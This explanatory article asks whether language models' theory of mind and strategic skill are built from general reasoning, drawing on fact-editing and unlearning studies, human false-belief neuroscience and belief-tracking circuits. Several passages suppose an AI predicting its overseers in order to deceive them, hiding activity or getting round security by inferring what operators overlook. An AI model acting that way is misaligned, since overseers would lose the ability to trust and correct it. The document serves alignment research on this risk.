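# Are social and strategic skills in language models built from general reasoning skills?

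## What is claimed when social and strategic skill is called a composition?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Much of that text is about people, including what they want, what they wrongly believe and how they will react to news. Models that predict this text well can also answer questions about such things. Researchers call this ability theory of mind, a term from psychology for attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to others and predicting behaviour from them. Strategic competence, which builds on theory of mind, is the ability to choose actions by predicting how other agents will respond. Those agents may include an overseer, which is a person or system that checks, grades or can correct what the model does.

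Some AI safety researchers would like powerful systems to lack the ability to model people and plan around them, since a system that cannot predict its overseer would have difficulty deceiving one. According to one argument, this ability cannot be deleted the way a stored fact can, because it isn't located in a particular part of the network. Removing it would damage the system across the board, because it reuses the machinery for inference, language and planning.

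A model either recalls that toluene, a common solvent, boils at about 111 °C or does not, and a model that lost this fact could still explain what boiling is. By contrast, predicting what a reviewer will object to in a draft paper requires several skills. The model has to follow the draft's reasoning, find where the evidence falls short of the claims, allow for what the reviewer knows and the author does not, and guess which faults this particular reviewer will mind. Much of this work doesn't involve reasoning about minds, and the same search for gaps would work just as well for checking a proof.

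Knowing that something is a skill rather than a fact does not establish whether it has a mechanism of its own. Addition is a skill, and a pocket calculator has a circuit that does only addition. A language model might likewise have parts that handle only social tasks, or it might handle them with parts that also do other jobs. This is an empirical question.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each token a long list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Each layer adds something to a token's vector and leaves the earlier contributions in place:

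hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is the vector after layer l, aₗ is what the layer's attention heads add, and mₗ is what its feed-forward module adds. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, which is how the model links a pronoun late in a sentence to a name at the start. The feed-forward module works on one token at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, define a neuron as a pair of vectors, one that detects a pattern in the residual stream and one that adds a corresponding output back into it.

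A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one computation. Researchers often investigate what a component does by ablation, which means disabling it by setting its activations (its numerical outputs on a given input) to zero or replacing them with others, and then checking which abilities suffer. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) reviews earlier experiments that found backup components that become active only when researchers disable the primary ones. An ablation that does no visible harm is therefore weak evidence that the component was idle.

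### A false belief, and four ways to handle it

Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested theory of mind with the false-belief task. For example, Maya puts the office key in a blue tin and goes to lunch. While she is out, Tom moves the key to a drawer. The question is where Maya will look first when she comes back for it. The correct answer is the tin, because she falsely believes the key is still there. A child or model that merely reports where the key is will answer "the drawer". To answer correctly, the child or model must keep track of both where the key is and where Maya last saw it, and base the answer on the second.

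A variant of the question can be asked about a computer record instead of a mind. The office computer backs up its inventory at noon, and at half past twelve Tom moves the key and updates the live inventory. According to the noon backup, where is the key? As in Maya's case, there are two records, and the question is about the one that is out of date. A model might answer both questions by the same steps, or it might have separate machinery that it uses only for Maya. Four positions on the scale between these extremes are worth distinguishing.

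| Possibility | How the model arrives at "the tin" | What a well-aimed ablation should do |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated store | Parameters that hold knowledge about minds, and do little else, supply the answer | Wipe out social answers and leave the rest alone |
| Specialised module fed by general parts | General parts parse the story and track the key; a module that serves only social tasks works out Maya's belief | Wipe out social answers if it hits the module; harm much else if it hits the parts that feed it |
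| General parts with a small specific remainder | General parts do nearly all the work; a few components direct them to Maya's record and away from the true state | Harm social answers, perhaps only partly, if it hits the remainder; harm much else otherwise |
| Nothing specific | The steps are the same as for the noon backup | Harm the backup question whenever it harms the question about Maya |

The line between the second and third possibilities is a matter of degree. It depends on how much of the inference happens inside the specific part. Nor need one answer hold for everything that goes under the name of social skill. Tracking a false belief in a four-sentence story could turn out to rely on something like a module, while working out how to get a plan past a suspicious auditor draws on general planning for almost all of its steps. (Neuroscientists argue over a similar scale for the human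 brain.)

### The composition claim and the removal claim

The argument about social skill conflates two claims. The composition claim is that a model performs social and strategic tasks by combining machinery it also uses for other tasks. The stronger removal claim is that taking social and strategic skill out of a model must therefore degrade its broad capability. The composition claim is false if the skill is held in a dedicated store, and true if the model has nothing specific to the skill or only a small remainder. The claim is harder to judge if the model has a specialised module, because the skill depends on the general parts but its most important step happens in the module.

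The inference marked by "therefore" in the removal claim is too strong. Many computer programs share one library of routines for sorting, searching and arithmetic. Deleting the library breaks all of them, but deleting one program leaves the library and the other programs working. Similarly, a model could compose its answer about Maya almost entirely from general parts and still depend on a few components that put those parts to that use. Disabling those components would remove the model's grasp of false beliefs and do little other damage. Also, if backup components take over when a shared part fails, even disabling shared parts may do limited damage to general ability.

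If the composition claim is true, a skill that is easy to remove may also be easy to relearn, because the general skills it is built from remain. In the same way, a competent programmer can soon rewrite a deleted program if the library it used is still there. The removal claim doesn't account for this. Researchers therefore follow a removal with a relearning test, a brief retraining that shows whether the skill was gone or only suppressed. A removal can also fail by doing too much damage to other abilities, but the composition claim by itself gives better grounds for expecting the skill to return.

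Conversely, removing a skill can damage other abilities even when the model composes nothing. Engineers call two skills entangled when they share components, so that changing one changes the other. Entanglement can arise from mere crowding. As *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) points out, a language model often holds more facts than it has neurons, so a single neuron has to serve several facts. Deleting one fact may then damage another that has no logical connection with it. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports an experiment on unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a trained model. The experiment held the training data and three unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. Removing the target knowledge consistently did less damage to the rest in the more disentangled models. The damage from a removal therefore depends partly on how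 a particular network has arranged its contents, and can't be inferred from the nature of the skill alone.

### Facts as the model case of a store

The argument assumes that facts, at least, are stored in places an engineer can access. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) provided the main support for this, using a method called causal tracing. The method runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the model predicts "Seattle". The second adds noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which usually spoils the prediction. The third adds the same noise but restores one internal state to its value from the first run, to measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers. On 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise lowered the probability of the right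 answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that site ran through feed-forward modules and little of it through attention.

They then tested the finding by rewriting facts. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats one weight matrix W in a middle feed-forward module as a lookup table, in which a key k (the pattern for a subject) retrieves a value (what the model then produces about it). To insert a new fact the method replaces W with

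Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where C summarises which keys usually occur, and Λ is a vector proportional to the gap between the value the matrix now returns for k and the value the editor wants. The formula forces the new answer for k while disturbing the other entries as little as possible. Over 7,500 false statements the edited model preferred the new answer to the true one practically every time, and in 96.4 percent of cases when the prompt had different wording. On similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, the model still preferred the true answer 75.4 percent of the time, against 78.1 percent before. After an edit that moved Pierre Curie from physics to medicine, the model wrote of him as a physician and did not turn Robert Millikan, another physicist, into one.

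This looks very much like a dedicated store. A year later, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) removed part of the support for that view in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They traced 652 facts individually in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and found that edits did not work better at the layers where tracing located the fact. At layer 6, the default layer for ROME in that model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 percent. The results were similar for erasing a fact, where one would most expect its location to matter. Even in the task variant designed to resemble causal tracing most closely, adding the tracing result explained only about 3 percentage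 points more of the variation.

So ROME worked, but not for the reason its inventors gave. Hase and colleagues suggested that tracing shows where information about a fact travels during a run, while editing shows where an intervention can override it. Hochman and colleagues have since studied 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For each fact, they looked for a minimal set of layers through which the subject's vector has to pass before the model can give the right answer. These sets averaged about six layers in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial embedding, and often skipped layers in between. In roughly four out of five cases, a longer alternative set deeper in the network also worked. An edit can therefore succeed at any stage the computation needs, wherever the fact itself may be stored. Hochman and colleagues leave open whether the model uses the alternative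 routes without intervention.

Not all the recent evidence points towards diffuse storage. Yona and colleagues searched for single neurons that respond consistently to one person or place, and found the clearest cases in Qwen2.5-7B. When they reversed the output of the neuron for Barack Obama and tripled its size, the model's recall of facts about Obama fell to about 12 percent of its normal level, while its recall for Donald Trump barely changed. Of 200 well-known entities, 131 had a neuron with this kind of selective effect. The result was weaker in the six other models they examined. The Obama neuron may also give access to facts about him without storing them.

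The choice of target also seems to matter. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) separated the components that look a fact up from those that later extract the answer, and found that edits to the lookup components held up better under rewording and retraining than edits guided by the kind of tracing Meng and colleagues used. In *LACUNA* (2026), Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues planted facts in known locations. They trained models on invented people's email addresses, phone numbers and similar details, and let the data for each group of people update only its own randomly chosen 5 percent of the eligible weights. Then they applied current unlearning methods and measured whether the changes fell on the right weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller of their two models, the best existing method scored 0.515. A simple method given the true locations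 scored 0.915 and also leaked the fewest addresses after retraining, although for phone and licence numbers the best existing method resisted retraining just as well.

Knowing a fact's true location helps a great deal in editing it, when it has one. The planted facts had locations by design, but the available tools seldom find them, and facts that a model learns in ordinary training may have no compact location, as Boglioni and colleagues concede. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) still describes locating a fact and then editing it as one of the mainstream approaches. The comparison with facts therefore supports the argument about social skill less well than it seems to. Facts are not each stored neatly in one place, yet engineers can change many of them or keep them out of the training data. If scattered, redundant machinery does not protect a fact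 from editing, it may not protect a skill either.

Carrying the comparison much further would be rash, because Meng and colleagues did not study logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, and Hase and colleagues warned that other forms of knowledge might behave differently from the short factual completions they used. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) explains that the field has stayed with facts because a fact has a clear unit to change (a subject, a relation and an object), a target output and established measures of success. Nobody has a comparable unit for a skill such as anticipating a reviewer's objections.

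### Systems that are meant to know little about people

The practical interest in this question goes back to *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 essay by Kumar and Garrabrant, two researchers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. The essay urges other researchers to put more effort into systems that do not model humans. Its central example is a system that designs a mass transit network for a new city and supports its sensible-looking proposals with good arguments. If the system has no model of human approval, it cannot have aimed to make the design look good, so a design that looks good is decent evidence that it is good. If the system does have such a model, the design may look good partly because it was shaped to please the judges, who have only their own judgement to check it with. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this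 as the loss of an independent audit.

They also worried about mistakes. If a bug gives a system the wrong objective, that seems less dangerous when the objective concerns puzzles than when it is the reverse of human preferences. They also wrote that "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." A system that tries to hide its activity or get round security will do so more easily if it can infer what its operators are likely to overlook.

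Kumar and Garrabrant had doubts about whether avoiding human models was feasible. They found it unclear how to put a system to good use if it has no grasp of what people want, since people mostly state tasks vaguely and rely on the listener to fill in the rest. Even abstract puzzles carry traces of whoever wrote them, and modelling humans might be the best way to perform well on many tasks. They thought developers should probably decide early in the design whether to avoid human models, and that a system that learns in a computer-generated virtual environment is much less likely to acquire them than one that learns from human text and video. Language models learn mainly from human text, so anyone who now wants one that doesn't model humans has to remove the ability or find a way to train a model without it. If the removal claim is true, removing the ability would sacrifice too much to be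 practical.

Critics of the proposal also raise a problem with oversight. If overseers grade only results, such as whether a predicted protein structure matches the measured one, the grades need contain little information about people. But many safety plans have overseers grade the reasoning as well, to catch a system that reaches good results by bad means. A system that learns from those grades also learns what the overseers notice, like and miss. Withholding this feedback to keep the system ignorant of people would remove one of the main ways of finding out that something has gone wrong. The extra information hardly matters for a system that does sales or marketing, because that work already involves learning about people. In physics or engineering, where avoiding human models looked most practical, the grading could become the system's main source of knowledge about people.

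How worrying this reply is depends on where social skill falls on the scale of four possibilities. If social skill needs a large store or module of its own, a system would presumably need a lot of data on human behaviour to build one, and a modest number of grades might not be enough. If it is a composition with only a small remainder, a capable physics system already has nearly all the parts and might need only a little exposure to its overseers to combine them.

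## Do people use general or dedicated machinery to think about other minds?

Psychologists and neuroscientists were debating whether social reasoning has its own machinery well before language models could be tested for it. Researchers who study the models took many of their hypotheses and one of their main methods from that debate. For example, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) sorted 46 test tasks by the brain network that handles each kind of task in people. Brain injury, such as from a stroke or an infection, also provides a rough equivalent of ablating part of a model.

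### The false-photograph control

A child who fails a false-belief task may have trouble reasoning about beliefs, or may have lost track of the story. The task also requires language, working memory and inhibitory control (here, resisting the urge to name the object's true location). To separate these explanations, researchers need a second task that makes the same language, memory and inhibitory demands but doesn't require thinking about anyone's mind.

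The psychologist Deborah Zaitchik devised one in 1990. *Testing the domain-specificity of a theory of mind deficit in brain-injured patients* (Apperly, Samson and colleagues, 2007) describes a typical version. Sally puts a marble in a basket, and someone photographs the scene with a Polaroid camera. While the picture develops, Anne moves the marble to a box. The test question is where the marble is in the photograph, which has the same form as the question about the noon backup of the office inventory. In Zaitchik's study, typically developing children did no better with photographs than with beliefs, and if anything slightly worse, so the results gave no sign that beliefs were especially hard for them.

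Saxe and Kanwisher (2003), in *People thinking about thinking people*, used the control in a brain imaging study. Twenty-eight adults read short stories and completed a sentence about each during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect measure of neural activity. In one story, a photographer takes a picture of an apple on a branch, and the wind blows the apple down before the film is developed. The adults took slightly longer to answer the photograph questions than the belief questions (2.8 seconds against 2.6), so extra activity for beliefs was unlikely to reflect extra difficulty.

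Saxe and Kanwisher subtracted the response to photograph stories from the response to belief stories in each small volume of the brain. The difference was large at the temporo-parietal junction, an area on each side of the brain where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, and in a few other places, including the medial prefrontal cortex behind the forehead. Fourteen of the adults also read about people's desires, people's appearance and inanimate objects. The junction responded more to desires than to appearance, and no more to appearance than to objects. It therefore seems to respond to what people think and want, rather than to people in general.

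Researchers now call this set of regions the theory-of-mind network. Saxe (2024) recalls that laboratories in different countries, using different tasks and scanners, all found basically the same regions. The comparison of beliefs with photographs also became a standard localizer, a pair of matched task sets used to find whatever responds differently to the two. *Left-Hemisphere Cortical Language Regions Respond Equally to Observed Dialogue and Monologue* describes a version with two runs, each with ten stories and lasting under five minutes. Researchers mark the areas that respond more to beliefs in each individual, then measure how those areas respond during other tasks. The procedure needs only two sets of inputs and a way to measure activity, so it can also be applied to the neurons of a language model.

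A localizer misses any region that responds equally to both kinds of story, because the subtraction cancels its activity. *The neuroscience of theory of mind* (Saxe and Baron-Cohen, 2006) describes an experiment that looked at such regions directly. Saxe's group located areas that people use for inhibitory control and for choosing between responses, and found that belief and photograph stories engaged them equally strongly. This matters for the composition claim because the localizer finds what belief reasoning adds to the shared machinery but doesn't measure how much the shared machinery contributes. The junction also responds to photograph stories. In seven people whom Saxe and Kanwisher scanned in two experiments, its signal averaged 1.6 percent above the resting level for beliefs and 0.7 percent for photographs.

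### The language network and the multiple demand network

If thinking about minds took only hard reasoning in words, two other brain networks should be enough for it. The language network lies in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) reports that this network responds reliably when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic or logic, read computer programs or reason about mental states. The multiple demand network, in the frontal and parietal lobes, is active during many kinds of hard tasks. Han and colleagues treat it as the network for formal reasoning, which in their tasks covers arithmetic, logic and code. The control regions that responded equally to beliefs and photographs do the kind of work neuroscientists attribute to this network.

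On this evidence, a person reading about Maya and her key uses the language network to parse the story, general control regions to keep the two locations apart, and the junction for something more. That resembles the specialised module fed by general parts. But a scan shows only which regions are active during a task, and an active region may not be necessary for it. *Schizophrenia as a Disorder of Social Communication* describes a patient with damage to the part of the medial prefrontal cortex that several fMRI studies had linked to theory of mind. The patient had trouble with planning and memory but passed a battery of theory-of-mind tests.

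### What patients lose and what they keep

The clearest separation is between theory of mind and grammar. A left-hemisphere stroke severely impaired the grammar of a young man known as PH, including his use of embedded clauses in sentences such as "Maya thinks that the key is in the tin". Some psychologists had proposed that people need this construction to represent beliefs. *Intact 1st and 2nd order false belief reasoning in a patient* reports that PH nevertheless performed almost perfectly on false-belief tasks and on a nonverbal task about what one person thinks another person thinks. Earlier reports had described two similar patients. Mahowald and colleagues add that people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all ability to produce or understand language, can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and handle complicated social situations.

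*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* objects that the patients in these well-known case studies had mainly lost grammar and could still match single words to pictures well above chance. People with more severe language damage would provide a better test, but they are rarer. In *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia*, 14 people with a degenerative disease that impairs grammar and fluent speech were less accurate than healthy people on a nonverbal false-belief task, and their ability to produce complex sentences best predicted their scores. Finding both impairments in a group does not show that one caused the other, particularly when the disease may have damaged several systems. One person who reasons well about beliefs without grammar is still enough to show that an adult can do so. However, PH's case does not show whether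 he could have learned to reason about beliefs without grammar.

The patients who matter most for the removal claim are those who lost theory of mind. *The left temporo-parietal junction is necessary for representing someone else's belief* (Samson, Apperly and colleagues, 2004) reported three, all with damage to the left junction. They watched silent videos in which a woman looks into two identical boxes, one of which contains an object, and leaves the room. A man swaps the boxes while she is away. She returns and marks the box that she wrongly believes has the object in it, and the viewer, who has never seen inside, must point to the other one. This version requires no language, and viewers don't have to suppress their own knowledge of where the object is, because they have none. All three patients failed, but they made no mistakes on control videos that made similar demands on memory and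 inhibition.

This looked like a selective loss of belief reasoning until the same researchers built a matching photograph task, with new videos in which the misleading clue was a Polaroid taken before the swap. Apperly and colleagues gave it to 11 brain-injured patients, including the three with damage to the left junction, 10 to 14 months after the belief task. Each patient had 12 trials and needed 10 correct answers to count as better than chance. Seven patients failed both tasks, and the other four passed both. The three with damage to the left junction still did well on the control trials, so their impairment was fairly specific, but it affected reasoning about outdated pictures as well as outdated beliefs. Apperly and colleagues acknowledge that people may instead use their machinery for beliefs when they reason about photographs, and the test cannot rule this out.

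*Impaired spontaneous belief inference following acquired damage* (Biervoye, Dricot and colleagues, 2016) describes two more patients. The damage they shared was almost entirely in the left junction. Both failed to take another person's belief into account unless someone explicitly told them to say what that person thought or would do. If the instruction restored the ability, the damaged tissue is unlikely to have contained all of it. These patients fit fairly well with the third possibility, that a few specific components direct general machinery to the other person's record of events.

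### Autism and the trouble with the control

The original argument for a dedicated mechanism came from studies of autistic children. Apperly and colleagues cite three studies from 1991 and 1992 in which autistic children did significantly better on tasks about outdated photographs or drawings than on tasks about false beliefs. If their difficulty were with memory, inhibition or representation in general, they should have struggled with both.

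Critics answered that the tasks are less alike than they look. Josef Perner pointed out that an old photograph correctly shows how things were, while a false belief is wrong about how things are now. James Russell and colleagues suspected that the photograph task also required less inhibitory control, because children can see a photograph but not a belief. They changed the task by photographing an empty scene and then adding an object to it. Autistic children did no better on this version than on the false-belief task. Virginia Slaughter found that typical children's scores on the photograph and belief tasks were not correlated, and that training children on one task did not help them with the other.

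Deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign show the same gap as autistic children, passing tests about photographs but struggling with tests about beliefs, according to *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*. Saxe and Baron-Cohen note that deaf children who learn to sign from birth show no delay. A lack of early conversation can therefore produce the gap without damage to a mechanism for beliefs. According to *Theory of Mind Deficit versus Faulty Procedural Memory in Autism Spectrum Disorders*, many autistic people who fail the standard task succeed when the story states what the character believes. For them, the difficult step may be working out the belief rather than predicting what someone who holds it will do.

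### The case for general machinery

Stone and Gerrans (2006), in *What's domain-specific about theory of mind?*, accept that people have dedicated low-level mechanisms, such as those for following another person's gaze or sharing attention to an object. They argue that higher-level reasoning about minds uses only general abilities: recursion (embedding one thought in another), metarepresentation (representing a representation, such as a belief or a picture), and executive functions such as inhibitory control. An autistic child may have all of these abilities and still misjudge beliefs because the social information they work from is poor. A patient with damage to the temporoparietal junction fails tasks about both beliefs and photographs because the general ability is impaired. These two kinds of fault seem to explain the known cases, so Stone and Gerrans see no need for an additional mechanism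 that handles only beliefs.

Their proposal falls between the possibilities described for Maya's key. The inference is general, but some of its inputs are specific to social life. Cutting off those inputs would impair social judgement but leave the reasoning machinery intact and reusable.

Jason Mitchell used an attention task to challenge the claim for a dedicated region. Studies had repeatedly found activity at the right temporo-parietal junction when people had to redirect their attention, but nobody had compared attention and belief tasks in the same people. In *Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind*, Mitchell (2008) gave 20 adults the belief localizer and a simple cueing task. In the cueing task, an arrow pointed left or right before an asterisk appeared. The asterisk appeared on the side the arrow had indicated in 120 trials and on the other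 side in 40. The area that the localizer had marked in each person also responded differently to misleading and accurate arrows, although the cueing task had no social content.

Supporters of a dedicated region had two replies. In *Distinct regions of right temporo-parietal junction are selective for theory of mind*, Triantafyllou, Brown and colleagues reported neighbouring but separate areas for beliefs and for attention. Mitchell's method would have had difficulty separating these areas, because the average peaks for the two kinds of task were under 8 millimetres apart in the earlier studies he reviewed, and his own analysis smoothed the images over about that distance. Young (2010) tested whether the region was only reacting to surprises, and found that it responded more to mental than to physical content whether or not the mental content was expected.

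Perner, who had criticised the photograph control, also produced some of the best evidence for a dedicated mechanism. Saxe and Baron-Cohen report that his group added stories about misleading maps and signs, which describe the present and so can be false in the way a belief can. The right junction responded to beliefs but not to maps, signs or photographs, while the left responded to all four. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking*, a meta-analysis that includes 15 comparisons of beliefs with photographs, found a similar split. The left junction, but not the right, responded both to false beliefs and to working out what another person can see from where they stand.

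The right junction is therefore the best candidate for a part used only for thinking about minds, and a general attention mechanism doesn't easily explain its response to maps. But the patients who failed belief tasks and passed the matched controls had damage on the left, where the response is less specific. They also failed tasks with photographs, as the imaging would predict. Their results don't test whether the right junction is necessary for thinking about minds.

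### What carries over to a trained network

These patients count against one general form of the removal claim, the claim that losing the ability to reason about false beliefs impairs all other abilities in any intelligent system. A person can lose this ability and still do well on matched tests of memory and inhibition. But the patients' loss also extended to reasoning about photographs, and every patient who failed the belief task had a deficit on at least one separate test of language, working memory or inhibition.

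A language model may not allow even that much separation. Han and colleagues point out that the brain uses roughly 20 percent of the body's energy, and that giving each kind of task its own neurons saves energy because few of them need to be active at once. Brains could therefore have specialised partly to save energy, a pressure that ordinary training doesn't apply to a language model. A stroke can also cause a selective loss because it destroys neighbouring tissue and brain functions cluster in space. The neurons within a transformer layer have no comparable spatial arrangement, so an engineer trying to produce a similar loss would have to find the relevant neurons individually. PH is also an uncertain guide because he could watch a woman look into a box, whereas a model that works only with text must infer every belief from language.

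## How does a language model work out what a character believes?

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a language model tracks a character's beliefs. It uses simple stories in which two people each do one thing to one object. In the standard example, Bob and Carla are working in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes the bottle or the cup contains. Unless the story says that one can see the other, Bob knows only about the bottle and Carla only about the cup, so the right answer about the other container is "unknown".

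The prompt also states the rules, including that a character forms a belief only by acting or by watching someone else act. The task therefore tests whether a model can apply a rule it has been given. Even so, only three of the 15 models tested scored above 80 percent both with and without sentences about who can see whom. The main analysis used one of these three, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scored 95 percent without such sentences and 92 percent with them.

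### From a name to a drink

As Llama processes the story, it marks each important word as the first or second of its kind, using what Prakash and colleagues call an ordering ID. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, the bottle is the first object and the cup the second, and beer and coffee are the first and second "states". The ID doesn't depend on the word itself, so Ana and her jar would get the same IDs as Bob and his bottle if they came first. The ID takes up only a few directions in the residual stream (a low-rank subspace), which leaves room in the same vector for other information.

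The model then copies these markers to the tokens where it will use them. The token "beer" receives the ordering IDs of Bob and the bottle. When the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains, copies of the same two IDs reach the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer". Prakash and colleagues use programming terms for these parts, calling the copy at "beer" an address, the copy at the colon a pointer, and the information stored beside the address a payload.

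An attention head uses the pointer to find the address. It multiplies the later token's vector by one weight matrix to get a query q, and each earlier token's vector by another to get a key k. The attention that token t pays to an earlier token s is then proportional to

exp(q_t · k_s / √d)

where d is the number of entries in the query. The pointer shapes the query and the address shapes the key. If they match, the product is large, and the head attends to "beer" and brings the payload forward. Prakash and colleagues call the whole operation a lookback.

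Answering the question about Bob takes two lookbacks. The binding lookback matches Bob and the bottle to the token "beer", but its payload is only beer's ordering ID, which amounts to "the first state". The answer lookback uses that ID as a new pointer and retrieves the word "beer". A model reads from left to right, so it processes the story before it reaches the question. Prakash and colleagues suggest that it therefore helps to leave addresses next to anything that might be needed later.

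Prakash and colleagues tested each step with an interchange intervention, which means running the model on two stories, copying an internal vector from one run into the other, and checking whether the answer changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. Each experiment used 80 cases that the model had answered correctly. In one, the original story was about Bob's beer and Carla's coffee, and the right answer was "coffee". The other story mentioned the characters and objects in the opposite order and used new drinks, so that the right answer was the first drink, "tea". When the researchers copied the vector at the final colon from the second story's run into the original's, using any layer after 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, because the vector already held the word. When they used layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This makes sense if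 the vector at that stage holds only a pointer to the first drink, which in the original story is beer.

| Layers in Llama-3-70B | Where | What the vector holds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 34 | Names and containers in the story | Their ordering IDs |
| 33 to 38 | Each drink | The address (IDs of the character and container) and the payload (ID of the drink) |
| 34 to 52 | The final colon | The ID of the right drink, serving as a pointer |
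| After 56 | The final colon | The drink itself |

Prakash and colleagues also tested whether the pointer and the address come from the same source. If they do, swapping the ordering IDs of the characters and containers should change both, so they would still match and the answer should stay the same. Holding the vectors at the drinks fixed during the swap should change only the pointer, so the model should name the other drink. Both predictions held. The interventions gave similar results in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, although in those models the researchers replaced whole vectors without isolating the smaller subspaces.

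### When one character can see the other

Suppose the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she can't observe his. Bob should now believe the cup contains coffee. The model handles this with a third operation, the visibility lookback. It assigns a visibility ID to the sentence about who can see whom. It keeps one copy of the ID at that sentence as an address and passes another to the question as a pointer. When the two match, the model retrieves information about the observed character and adds that information to what it attributes to the observer.

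The evidence for this step comes from changing "cannot observe" to "can observe" in a second story and copying the model's states from that story into the original. Replacing only the states at the visibility sentence altered the answer when the copied states came from layers 10 to 23. Replacing only those at the question and answer tokens did so after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, the answer changed only when both sets were replaced, as one would expect if the pointer and address have to match. Prakash and colleagues are less sure what the payload is. Their best guess is the ordering ID of the observed character, which would let the model use Carla's part of the story when answering about Bob.

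The account has only been shown to hold for short, orderly stories. When stories had three characters, three objects and three states, none of the three best models could consistently handle the sentences about visibility. Qwen still used the binding and answer lookbacks when those sentences were left out. Prakash and colleagues also found preliminary evidence of lookbacks on BigToM, a benchmark with more natural stories that include false beliefs, but the directions in the network that carried the pointer differed significantly from those for the restaurant stories.

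### Are these parts also used when no minds are involved?

Nothing in the binding or answer lookback is specific to beliefs. "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" has the same answer as "What did Bob put in the bottle?", and ordering IDs could equally well match parcels to addresses in a list. If a model uses the same components to answer both questions about Bob, the composition claim holds for at least this part of theory of mind.

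The ideas behind the lookback came from research on text that had little to do with minds. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) proposed that a model gives an entity and its attribute the same abstract label, called a binding ID, and later finds the attribute by matching labels. Its experiments also showed that binding IDs could be transplanted from entirely different tasks. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) identified ordering IDs in a task about which box contains which item. That task requires the model to track facts such as the coffee being in Box Z, but not what any character knows about them.

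More recent work has found mechanisms closely related to the lookback in such tasks. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, gave four Gemma and Llama models a list of boxes and their contents, followed by an instruction to swap the contents of two boxes. The models kept their original record of the boxes after the swap, rather than rewriting it, and worked out which entry to read when the question came. In Gemma2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer correctly 89 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for random sets of 38 heads. One group of heads in this circuit acted as a pointer. When Oh and Demberg gave these heads the attention pattern from a story with a different arrangement of boxes, the model's preference shifted to the item at the new location. They write that this mechanism resembles the lookback.

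Their finding also suggests how a model could answer a question about Maya without a special place to store false beliefs. If the original record survives a change, the model only has to read the old location of her key from it. But Oh and Demberg did not test stories about beliefs, and none of their four models was among the three that Prakash and colleagues analysed.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied similar retrieval in nine models, using sentences such as "Ann loves pie", which mention people but require no inference about their minds. Earlier work had found that models retrieve the answer by its position when there are only two or three pairs of entities, much as they do with Bob and Carla. In a list of 20 groups, position explained only about 20 percent of the answers for groups in the middle. The models made up for this in two ways. In lexical retrieval,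 the model uses the word in the question, such as "Ann", to find its group. In reflexive retrieval, it uses a pointer directly to the answer word. A formula combining all three mechanisms reached 95 percent agreement with the models' predictions. The two-character stories may therefore show the simplest form of a more varied system, and a model that follows a long meeting with many participants probably can't rely on ordering IDs alone.

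This evidence shows that models use similar algorithms for beliefs and for boxes, but not that they use the same components. Prakash and colleagues did not run a version of their stories without minds, so the overlap in their study is inferred. This matters for the removal claim because, if a model has separate copies of the same machinery, deleting one leaves the other working. The BigToM result is a reason for caution, since the same model used different directions for the same step in two sets of stories about beliefs. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) adds that earlier circuit studies of entity tracking relied on artificial tasks, so their results may not carry over to natural narratives.

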